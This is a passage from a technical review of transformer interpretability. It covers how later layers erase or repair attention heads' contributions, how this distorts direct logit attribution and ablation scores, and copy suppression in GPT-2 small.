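Janiak and colleagues then measured the effect on DLA. At every position in 30 text samples, they projected L0H2's output onto the difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. They did the same for the part of the six erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two scores had a correlation of −0.702, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

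That is noticeably less than 90.7%. One figure concerns the whole vector, while the other concerns its projection onto a single direction and counts only the response that runs through the heads' values. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a score shrinks by the same fraction as the vector it is computed from.

They also constructed prompts on which L0H2's score is misleading. They looked for tokens whose unembedding directions align with L0H2's usual output and, for each one, wrote a prompt that made it the model's top prediction.

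| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition, up to "def" | __ | get | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, L0H2 has a substantial score in favour of the top prediction. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input 300 times with unrelated text of the same length, and its score barely changed. The same test drastically changed the score of the highest-scoring head on each prompt. L0H2 can't have computed the answer from the prompt, because it favours "bottom" over "top" even when the text has nothing to do with cupboards.

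Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. That conclusion goes further than their test supports, because they recomputed the head's score and not the model's output. A head that writes the same vector everywhere still directly affects the logits, just as a fixed bias would. The evidence that the model cancels most of that effect comes from the erasure measurements on ordinary text.

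They recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, and using activation patching alongside DLA. Averaging would expose L0H2, because on a prompt that ended "either on the bottom or on the", its usual output would count against the right answer and the two scores would roughly cancel. But averaging can't reveal that later layers erase the output of a head that tracks the answer. If they removed 70% of a name mover's contribution on every prompt, its average score would be just as inflated as each individual one. Patching would reveal the erasure, because it lets the later layers respond.

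The study covers one head in one small model, as its authors acknowledge. It shows that erasure can badly distort a score, but not how often this happens.

### Adjacent layers that write against each other

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar between whole layers of much larger models. The paper measures what each layer adds to the residual stream, attention and MLP parts together, on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each pair of layers, it compares the two additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven open-weight families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network. The additions of layers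 further apart were mostly perpendicular or similar in direction.

A cosine isn't yet a fraction erased. If one layer adds $c_i$ and the next adds $c_{i+1}$, the projection ratio of the second onto the first is

$$\text{PR}(c_{i+1}, c_i) = \cos(c_{i+1}, c_i)\,\frac{\lVert c_{i+1}\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert}.$$

If two layers' output vectors have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels 20% of the first. If the second vector is twice as long, it cancels 40%.

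Chance wouldn't produce cosines like these. Two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, their main model, have an expected cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/64, so a value of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Real layer outputs are less spread out than random vectors, with 500 to 800 dimensions accounting for 80% of their variance, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent layers' outputs on different tokens. Those cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, which still puts −0.1 about three standard deviations below the average.

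The effect develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, then strengthened and spread. MLP layers seem to cause most of the effect, because their outputs oppose those of both the previous MLP layer and the preceding attention layer, while the outputs of different attention layers tend to agree. The larger models differ in this from GELU-4L, where attention heads did the erasing.

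To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's addition to between zero and twice its normal size before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to the addition grew roughly in proportion to the addition's size, and began to level off above about three times the normal size. When they removed the addition, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing vector instead of against it.

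They then asked whether the next layer shrinks everything evenly. For a small addition $\Delta$ to its input, a layer's output changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's derivatives. The response points against $\Delta$ if $\Delta\cdot J\Delta$ is negative, and

$$\Delta\cdot J\Delta = \sum_k \lambda_k q_k^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix $\tfrac12(J+J^\top)$ and $q_k$ is the size of $\Delta$ along the $k$-th eigenvector. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer fully cancels whatever arrives along that direction, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 means that it adds half as much again.

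Patrawala and colleagues examined 50 cases where adjacent layers opposed each other, and in each took the fifty eigenvectors along which the earlier layer's addition was largest. These directions account for more than 15% of the addition's variance. Their eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, whereas in 50 cases without opposition they clustered at zero. The researchers propose that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. For "202" at the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the first two. They say they did not test this hypothesis.

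### Does the next layer single out what the last one wrote?

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, argue that it doesn't. They ran the next MLP layer twice, with and without the previous layer's addition $v$ in its input. This splits what the next layer writes along $v$, as a fraction of $v$'s length, into three terms:

$$\frac{\hat v\cdot c_{i+1}}{\lVert v\rVert} = A + C - D.$$

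Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, $A$ is what the attention heads write along $v$, and $C$ is what the MLP layer would write along $v$ if $v$ were absent from its input. $D$, the damping, is how much less the MLP layer writes along $v$ because $v$ is in its input, and it corresponds to erasure by the MLP layer. The terms $A$ and $C$ are closer to the second row of the table at the start of this section, since $C$ doesn't depend on $v$ and $A$ depends on it only slightly.

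In ten models with gated MLP layers, the kind that most current models use, the next MLP layer damped $v$ slightly less than it damped the same layer's addition at a different token. In nine of the ten, the damping of $v$ was within 9% of the damping of a random direction. The two clusters of eigenvalues also appeared for the addition at the other token, so they aren't evidence that a layer identifies the previous layer's mistakes.

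The activation function causes this. A gated neuron multiplies what it reads by a gate value, often SiLU$(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the gate's input. When $t$ is negative, the gate is closed, but SiLU gives a negative value instead of the ideal zero. At $t=-1$ the value is −0.27, so a neuron that writes in the direction it reads subtracts about a quarter of what it would have added with a gate value of 1. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a typical token. Across the whole layer, their negative values together remove 15% to 46% of an average direction. Individual directions vary widely, and the MLP layer amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

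Dam and Gopalakrishnan confirmed this by training two models further while gradually setting the negative part of the activation to zero. The average cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.222 to +0.148 in Llama-3.2-1B. Copies trained the same way with the original activation kept most of the opposition between layers. The altered models predicted text somewhat worse, so the leaks may be useful, or the models may have needed longer to adapt.

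They also found the opposition weaker than reported. They used the code that Patrawala and colleagues released and measured an average of −0.123 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in the layers where the effect is concentrated, and −0.025 over all adjacent pairs. Only the strongest pairs reached −0.2.

General damping may distort projection scores more than targeted correction would, because it applies to most of what a head writes, right or wrong. Damping may also accumulate across layers, since MLP layers two layers later still damped an addition at 90% to 95% of the original rate. If each of three MLP layers removed a quarter of what remained, only 42% would be left. Scores should therefore tend to overstate the lasting effect of early heads more than that of late ones, although this calculation ignores anything that later attention heads restore.

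### GPT-2 and Phi

Patrawala and colleagues did not find the effect in two model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. They suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might be the reason. The absence matters because GPT-2 small is the model behind the IOI circuit and much of the other evidence on projection scores, and opposition between layers can't explain puzzles in a model that lacks it. Even if scores work well in GPT-2, they may work less well in Llama or Qwen, where the next layer tends to cancel part of what a head writes.

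Dam and Gopalakrishnan's results complicate this explanation. The table gives their averages for four models, over layers from about one-eighth to five-eighths of the way through each network. They first removed each layer's average output and a few unusually large coordinates.

| Model | Attention ($A$) | MLP layer without $v$ ($C$) | Damping ($D$) | Net ($A+C-D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
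| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.148 | −0.048 |
| GPT-2 | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 |

Phi-3-mini has weak opposition between adjacent layers, which a component common to all tokens had hidden. In GPT-2, MLP layers damp what the previous layer wrote by about 14%, but adjacent layers reinforce each other overall because the next layer writes even more in the same direction for other reasons. The damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights, not from leaking gates, which GPT-2 lacks. Elhage and colleagues took this kind of neuron as a hint of memory management.

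So some erasure does occur in GPT-2. A head's contribution to the final stream depends on how later components respond to its output, and they can counteract that output even when the cosine between layers is positive. But the 14% is an average over whole layers in the first five-eighths of the network, so it doesn't cover GPT-2 small's name movers, which are in layers 9 and 10 of 12.

### From whole layers to one head's answer

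Adjacent layers can clearly oppose each other without the later one erasing the part of a head's output that favours the right answer, because that part is a tiny fraction of what a layer writes. Suppose the stream has three coordinates and the second is the answer's direction. A layer adds (10, 1, 0), and the 1 comes from a head with a score of 1.

| Next layer adds | Cosine with the first layer's addition | Answer coordinate after both layers |
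|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0.4, 9.6) | −0.20 | 1.4 |
| (0.1, −1, 9.8) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the layers oppose each other about as strongly as Patrawala and colleagues reported, yet the next layer reinforces the answer. In the second row, the layers are perpendicular overall, yet the answer is gone. The cosine mostly reflects the large first coordinate, which is unrelated to the answer. The opposition between layers is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, whereas heads with high scores for the answer tend to come late.

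Erasure of a head's contribution has to be measured along the answer's direction, with and without the head. Let $g = G(u_{\text{right}}-u_{\text{wrong}})/\sigma(r)$, with the final scale frozen, so that the head's score on the logit difference is $g\cdot h$. Let $c_k$ be the output of later component $k$ in the intact model and $c_k'$ its output after the experimenter removes $h$ from the stream. The fraction of the score that later components cancel is

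$$e = -\frac{\sum_k g\cdot(c_k - c_k')}{g\cdot h}.$$

In the example that opened this section, $e$ is 0.7 if the MLP layer responds to the head and 0 if the layer subtracts 1.4 whether or not the head is present. The individual terms show which components are responsible. An eraser's score is negative in the intact model and moves towards zero when the head is removed. A backup head, which contributes only when the first head is missing, would also make $e$ positive, but its score would start near zero and rise.

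Removing all of $h$ also removes any other information in the head's output. A stricter version of the experiment removes only the part along the answer direction $g$, which is $\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$. If the later components respond as strongly as they did to removing all of $h$, they are reacting to the answer itself. The experiment also needs a comparison with equally large additions in unrelated directions, because a gated MLP layer damps most of its input. Without that comparison, ordinary damping could be mistaken for a mechanism that suppresses this particular answer.

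The regression by Janiak and colleagues comes closest to this measurement. It follows one head's effect along the difference between two tokens, but it counts only the responses of six heads through their values. Neither study of adjacent layers projected the layers' outputs onto an answer.

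## Why does removing a head often change the answer less than its score predicts?

Removing a head changes the input of every later component, and later components often respond in a way that makes up part of the loss. This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

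Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right answer's logit. Removing the head changes that direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has replaced 60% of the head's direct effect.

| Head's direct effect | Change in the logit on removal | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
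| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the answer does better without the head |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components work worse without the head |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that opposed the answer |

Rushing and Nanda call the fourth case downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

With the final scale frozen, the total effect of the ablation is the sum of its direct and indirect effects, so self-repair is the indirect effect. As a fraction of the head's score, it equals the cancelled fraction $e$ defined at the end of the previous section, so erasure in the intact model appears as self-repair once the head is ablated. Self-repair is also a net figure. A head might supply 0.5 to the answer and also help a later head find the right position. If other components restored the full 0.5 but the later head's contribution fell by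 0.2, the formula would give 0.3.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues noticed backup heads in the IOI circuit in 2022. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a much larger model on a different task. They took 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, which pairs a subject such as "Honus Wagner" with a relation such as "professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt they projected the output of every attention layer and MLP layer in their 32-layer Chinchilla model onto the model's top prediction. They then replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the top prediction's logit fell.

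For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its projection implied, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. This was unexpected, because removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and might also break later layers that depend on it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's projection after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they admit that the comparison is loose because sometimes only one layer compensates and the model still does worse on average. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the top prediction's logit, and they lowered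 it less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated.

For the full dataset, they added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers and called the sum the compensatory effect:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{\text{later attention layers}} \Delta\text{DE} \;+\; \sum_{\text{later MLP layers}} \Delta\text{DE}.$$

They then fitted a line between this sum and the ablated layer's direct effect across prompts. The fit, which measures how predictable the response was, was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The slope, which measures how much of the loss was restored, was below one at every layer past the thirteenth. The response was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that had contributed 2 logits would therefore lower the answer's logit by about 0.6.

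The relationship did not hold in the early or last layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, as one would expect of layers that affect the logits only through later layers. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond to their removal.

Which layers responded also depended on the depth of the ablated layer. When earlier layers were ablated, changes in later attention layers made up a considerable part of the response. By layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less.

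McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model in which one component outputs $x$ and a later component responds to it by outputting $f$, so the total output is $y = x + f$. Normally $x = 1$.

| | $f$ with $x$ intact | $y$ | $f$ with $x$ removed | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both rows, $x$ has a direct effect of 1, but removing it has no total effect. In the first row, this is because $x$ adds nothing to the final output even when it is present. In the second, $x$ does contribute, but if it were removed, the same contribution would come from elsewhere.

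McGrath and colleagues ablated only whole layers, so their results don't show how the network responds to the loss of a single head. They also used factual-recall prompts, which are one narrow kind of prompt.

### Was dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Dropout switches off random parts of a model during training, which favors spreading each job over several heads. But Chinchilla showed the Hydra effect even though it was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a variant that skips whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis.

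Self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2. Settling that would require training the same model with and without it. Patrawala and colleagues also tentatively linked dropout to the absence of opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Phi. If both conjectures are right, dropout encourages self-repair through backup but discourages self-repair through erasure.

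Self-repair is harder to explain in models trained without dropout. A model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so any capacity it uses to cope with such a loss seems wasted. McGrath and colleagues discuss two possible explanations but test neither. One is a conjecture they call natural dropout: if gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, a network that can cope with the breakage will do better. The other is a suggestion that self-repair results from superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

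### Single heads on ordinary text

In 2024 Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs when a single head is removed, across all kinds of text. They tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on The Pile, Pythia's training data, using a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, which on average has almost no projection onto the right token. This changes the head's direct effect by roughly minus its score, so one can compare the score directly with the damage to the answer.

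A typical head matters on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text consists mostly of cases where the head does nothing. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing the head still lowered the right token's logit by a small but noticeable amount.

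In Pythia-410M, the network seemed on average to repair the loss of each of two heads, but the amount of repair varied widely across 5,000 tokens. On some tokens the network compensated for almost nothing, and on others it compensated for more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. Another head, 20.14, often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relationship to the damage from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the network may repair the loss of that head almost completely.

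Removing whole layers at once was the suspected cause of the noise in McGrath and colleagues' results, but removing single heads gave results that were at least as noisy. A rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" therefore doesn't hold, and multiplying projection scores by a constant doesn't correct them. The amount of repair may also depend on the size of the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models suffer comparable losses on the IOI task, smaller models restore most of the loss and larger models restore little of it.

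Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Pythia runs the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so no head or MLP layer receives the output of the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation could therefore cause this self-repair.

### Repair through the final normalisation

Let $v$ be the right token's unembedding direction with the learned gains included, $r$ the final stream and $\sigma$ its scale. An ablation in the last layer adds $\Delta h$ to the stream and changes the scale to $\sigma'$. The logit before the ablation is $v\cdot r/\sigma$, and the logit afterwards is

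$$\text{logit}' = \frac{v\cdot(r+\Delta h)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = v\cdot\Delta h/\sigma$ uses the original scale, as the projection score does. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

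The first term rescales the logit that was already there, and the second rescales the head's own change. Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ from both sides leaves the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\left(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}\right).$$

If removing a head shrinks the residual stream and the remaining logit is still positive, normalisation scales that logit up, which counteracts the removal. For example, if the answer's logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, removing the head leaves 9.5 before normalisation rescales it.

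| $\sigma/\sigma'$ | Logit after removal | Change | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 9.69 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1.04 | 9.88 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| 1.06 | 10.07 | +0.07 | 0.57 |

If removing a head shrinks the residual stream by a few percent, the final normalization scales up the whole logit by a similar percentage. This can completely hide the loss of a head that supplied only a twentieth of the logit. The calculation assumes centred logits, because adding a constant to all of them would change how much of the loss appears to be repaired.

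This kind of repair restores none of the head's information. It multiplies every logit by the same factor, which can't change the order of the tokens. It only shifts probability towards the tokens that already have the highest logits without the head.

The stream usually shrinks for a simple geometric reason. If $q$ is everything in the final stream apart from the head's output $h$, then

$$\lVert q+h\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + 2\,q\cdot h + \lVert h\rVert^2 .$$

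Deleting $h$ removes the last two terms, so the stream gets shorter unless $q$ points substantially against $h$. Rushing and Nanda argue that $q$ and $h$ usually point in broadly the same direction, especially on tokens where the head strongly favours the right answer, since other components probably favour it too. Resample ablation should shrink the stream less reliably than zero ablation, because the replacement vector from another prompt adds some length back. This fits their measurements for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M. On the head's top 2% of tokens, zero ablation shrank the stream 100% of the time, mean ablation 98.75% and resample ablation 90.66%. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, though, all three types of ablation had similar effects on the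 scale.

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much self-repair comes from the final normalisation scale by subtracting the changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair. On each head's top 2% of tokens, they divided the remainder by the head's direct effect, limited the result to between 0 and 100%, and took the average. This average was about 30% in many layers of most models.

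Rushing and Nanda describe this number as only a rough indication, with good reason. Without the limits, tokens with a small direct effect produce very large ratios that dominate the average. Even with the limits, an average of 30% could mean that normalisation offsets 30% of the loss on every token, or that it offsets the whole loss on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They also describe the number sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect, which is what their calculation measures, and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. These can differ a lot. In the example that opened this section, normalisation might supply 0.15 of the 0.3 logits of repair, which is 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

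Later work confirms that the frozen scale matters. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared each GPT-2 small head's projection score with its exact direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The two differed by 49% of the average size of the exact effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). The difference fell to zero after the model was fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The 49% counts errors in both directions over all tokens, so it isn't an estimate of self-repair.

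How much normalisation contributes also depends on the intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) swapped activations between paired true and false statements instead of deleting them, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the later components' response. A swap needn't shrink the residual stream, and they accept that normalisation has a real effect when activations are deleted. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed groups of heads in GPT-2 XL, normalisation contributed at most 0.21 logits. An experimenter can remove this contribution by freezing the final normalisation scale during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest.

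### Neurons that stop erasing

Except in the last layer, heads and MLP layers can also respond to an ablation. McGrath and colleagues traced part of the response to whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to single neurons. An MLP neuron writes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so each neuron has its own direct effect. Suppose a neuron contributes −0.35 to the right answer's logit in the intact model and −0.05 after a head is removed. The neuron still lowers the logit, but the change supplies 0.3 logits of self-repair, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

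Researchers ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most for the ablation. On most of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had opposed the right answer before the ablation and opposed it less afterwards. The layer's total output almost always favoured the right answer, so these erasing neurons could not be detected from the total alone.

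A few neurons often accounted for a large part of the repair. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, whose final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the top repairing neuron alone restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Researchers therefore can't prevent repair across prompts by freezing one fixed set of neurons.

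Picking the largest of thousands of changes will always turn up some big ones, and the top neurons' repairs can add up to more than the layer's total repair because other neurons change in the opposite direction. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly respond to the ablation, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was typically an eraser. They concluded in 2024 that anti-erasure was one mechanism among several and that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean explanation. Ahmad and colleagues have since argued that it does, because the components responsible were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model.

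### Can ablation still find the important heads?

Rushing and Nanda think that removing heads can usually still identify the important ones despite self-repair. Someone looking for a circuit needs to know which heads belong in it, but doesn't need the exact effect of each. Importance is heavy-tailed (a few heads matter a great deal and most hardly matter), so even if self-repair hides most of an important head's effect, the remainder still stands out. The invented numbers below show where this works and where it doesn't.

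| Head | Projection score | Share repaired | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 70% | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.5 | 80% | 0.10 |
| R | 0.3 | 0% | 0.30 |
| S | 0.02 | 0% | 0.02 |

Head P clearly matters and head S clearly doesn't, with or without repair. But a researcher who keeps every head whose removal weakens the answer by more than 0.2 would keep R and drop Q, although Q contributes more to the answer. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this problem for borderline heads that differ in how much repair follows their removal.

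The argument also fails if repair is complete or overshoots, because an important head then looks useless or even harmful. Repair is incomplete on average over ordinary text, but Rushing and Nanda warn that it can be complete on some narrow sets of prompts, and circuit research mostly uses narrow sets.

Compensation also complicates automated searches that remove components one after another, as McGrath and colleagues found while building one. Such a search measures each new effect in a network that has already compensated for the earlier removals, so its results may not hold for the intact network. Compensation is usually incomplete, though, so the search can still detect some effect.

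If the network fully compensates for a head's removal, it isn't obvious whether the head counts as important. The head supplied the answer, but the network would have produced the same answer without it. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause brings about an outcome that a second cause would otherwise have brought about. McGrath and colleagues suggest borrowing from the theory of actual causality, which deals with how to identify the cause in such cases.

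### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce and that training did not prepare it for. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but they doubted this after finding that a good part of the repair came from a change of scale. They warn that other instances of repair might also be side effects. They recommend interventions that stay closer to normal operation, for example by avoiding zero ablation or patching a single path instead of a head's whole output.

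Self-repair seems to depend on what was removed, not only on the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision (2026)* studied an image model that mixes attention with another kind of layer. It compared removing a block with disturbances of equal size that were unrelated to what the block had computed, and found that compensation depended on the missing content. The Hydra effect, in which an attention layer starts to write more of the right answer, also suggests a more specific response than a general reaction to disturbance. But the evidence on matched disturbances comes from a vision model, and language models may differ.

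### Iterative inference

The iterative inference hypothesis, which goes back to work on residual networks in 2017 and 2018, would explain why models can compensate for a removed head even though they never need to. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer tends to reduce the draft's error. Many heads in different layers can then do the same job.

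Rushing and Nanda describe a mechanism that would produce self-repair. An early component writes a signal that triggers a task, such as copying a name. The first capable head to read the signal does the task and probably also writes a signal that it is done, which stops later heads from repeating it. If an experimenter removes the first head, the original signal is still in the residual stream, and a later head does the task instead. This mechanism doesn't require dedicated spare heads or a training process that rewards robustness to missing parts.

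Rushing and Nanda point out that the right token's logit usually builds up over many components, and that predictions remain fairly accurate without the final layer. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text when all heads are intact, so they already have this ability but mostly don't use it on the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)* reports that the direct effect of one of them, head 10.6, on the logit difference rises from 0.07 to 0.21 once the main name movers are removed. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the main name movers read, the backup heads started copying names. This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to deleting everything between the two groups of heads, including the main name movers' output.

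They also added a head's output to its own input and ran the head again. Some heads then contributed less to the answer, as expected if heads do less when their contribution is already present. For one head in GPT-2 medium, the drop was roughly proportional to the amount added. But other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. A head that simply counteracts whatever is already in the stream would also contribute less, even if the hypothesis were false.

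*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers (2026)* adds some support. It ran some layers of trained models more than once, without changing any weights, and found small but consistent gains in accuracy. That makes sense if those layers refine a draft, since a second pass can refine it further.

Other parts of a model don't fit the idea of iterative inference. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. The IOI circuit also depends on a fixed order of steps. The S-inhibition heads need the information that earlier heads left at the second "John", and they must act before the name movers, so few later heads can replace them. Earlier research summarised in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively? (2026)* divides a model's layers into four phases: assembling tokens into words, building features,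 combining candidate predictions and suppressing irrelevant features. Iterative inference describes the third phase well, and perhaps the fourth, but the first two look more like preparation than successive drafts of an answer.

If only the later phases work iteratively, damage to early layers should be harder to repair. *Is One Layer Enough? (2026)* reports such a case in models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping, repeating or swapping layers often lowered performance, which then recovered over the following layers. In one of the models, TabPFN 2.5, performance typically didn't recover if the change was in an early layer.

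## Do other components step in, or do they stop pushing back?

Self-repair can happen because a backup starts to contribute once a head is removed, or because another component stops opposing that head's output. In the first case, the projection score correctly describes what the head adds in the intact model, and ablation understates that contribution. In the second, the score is too high and ablation gives the better estimate.

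### A head that suppresses copied words

The clearest example of opposition is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (also written L10H7), one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head across OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They call its behavior copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In a sample of the predictions the head affected most, 80% fitted this description.

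The head's weights also suggest that it attends to tokens the model is predicting and lowers their logits. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues computed what the head would write if it attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then used each token's unembedding direction as the head's query, as though the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that only matches similar tokens might also produce this result. But the match was much weaker when the query came from the token's input representation, so the head seems to respond to predictions.

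To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed all of its output except the part that lowered each source token's own logit, and kept that part only for the 5% of source tokens the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another).

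The percentage depends heavily on the test. It was 45% when measured by the absolute change in prediction loss. A stricter test let the head's attention to each token depend only on how strongly the residual stream pointed in that token's unembedding direction. That preserved 25%, or 61% after allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token. Copy suppression is clearly the head's main function, but its attention depends on more than the predicted token's direction.

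Suppressing repeated words is usually useful. Without head 10.7's direct effect, GPT-2 small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. On the IOI task, though, the right answer is a word from earlier in the sentence. The name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary" as it would for any other copied word.

### How much of the repair in GPT-2 small is copy suppression?

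Removing the name movers leaves head 10.7 with much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this dependence by replacing the name movers' input to the negative name movers with their output on sentences about unrelated names. Both negative heads then attended about equally to the two names in the sentence. They had attended more to "Mary" only because the name movers were predicting it.

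They also measured how much of the repair this accounts for. If $x_c$ is a later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the name movers are gone, and $y_c$ is its contribution afterwards, then the head's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} .$$

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together have a share of 39%. The measurements cover later attention heads but not MLP layers or the final normalisation. The denominator is a net figure, so any head whose contribution falls makes every other head's share larger.

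Much of the remaining repair comes from backup heads, which behave in the opposite way.

| | Negative name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Attention to "Mary" while the name movers copy it | Higher | Lower |
| After removal of the name movers | Attend less, so subtract less | Attend more, so add more |

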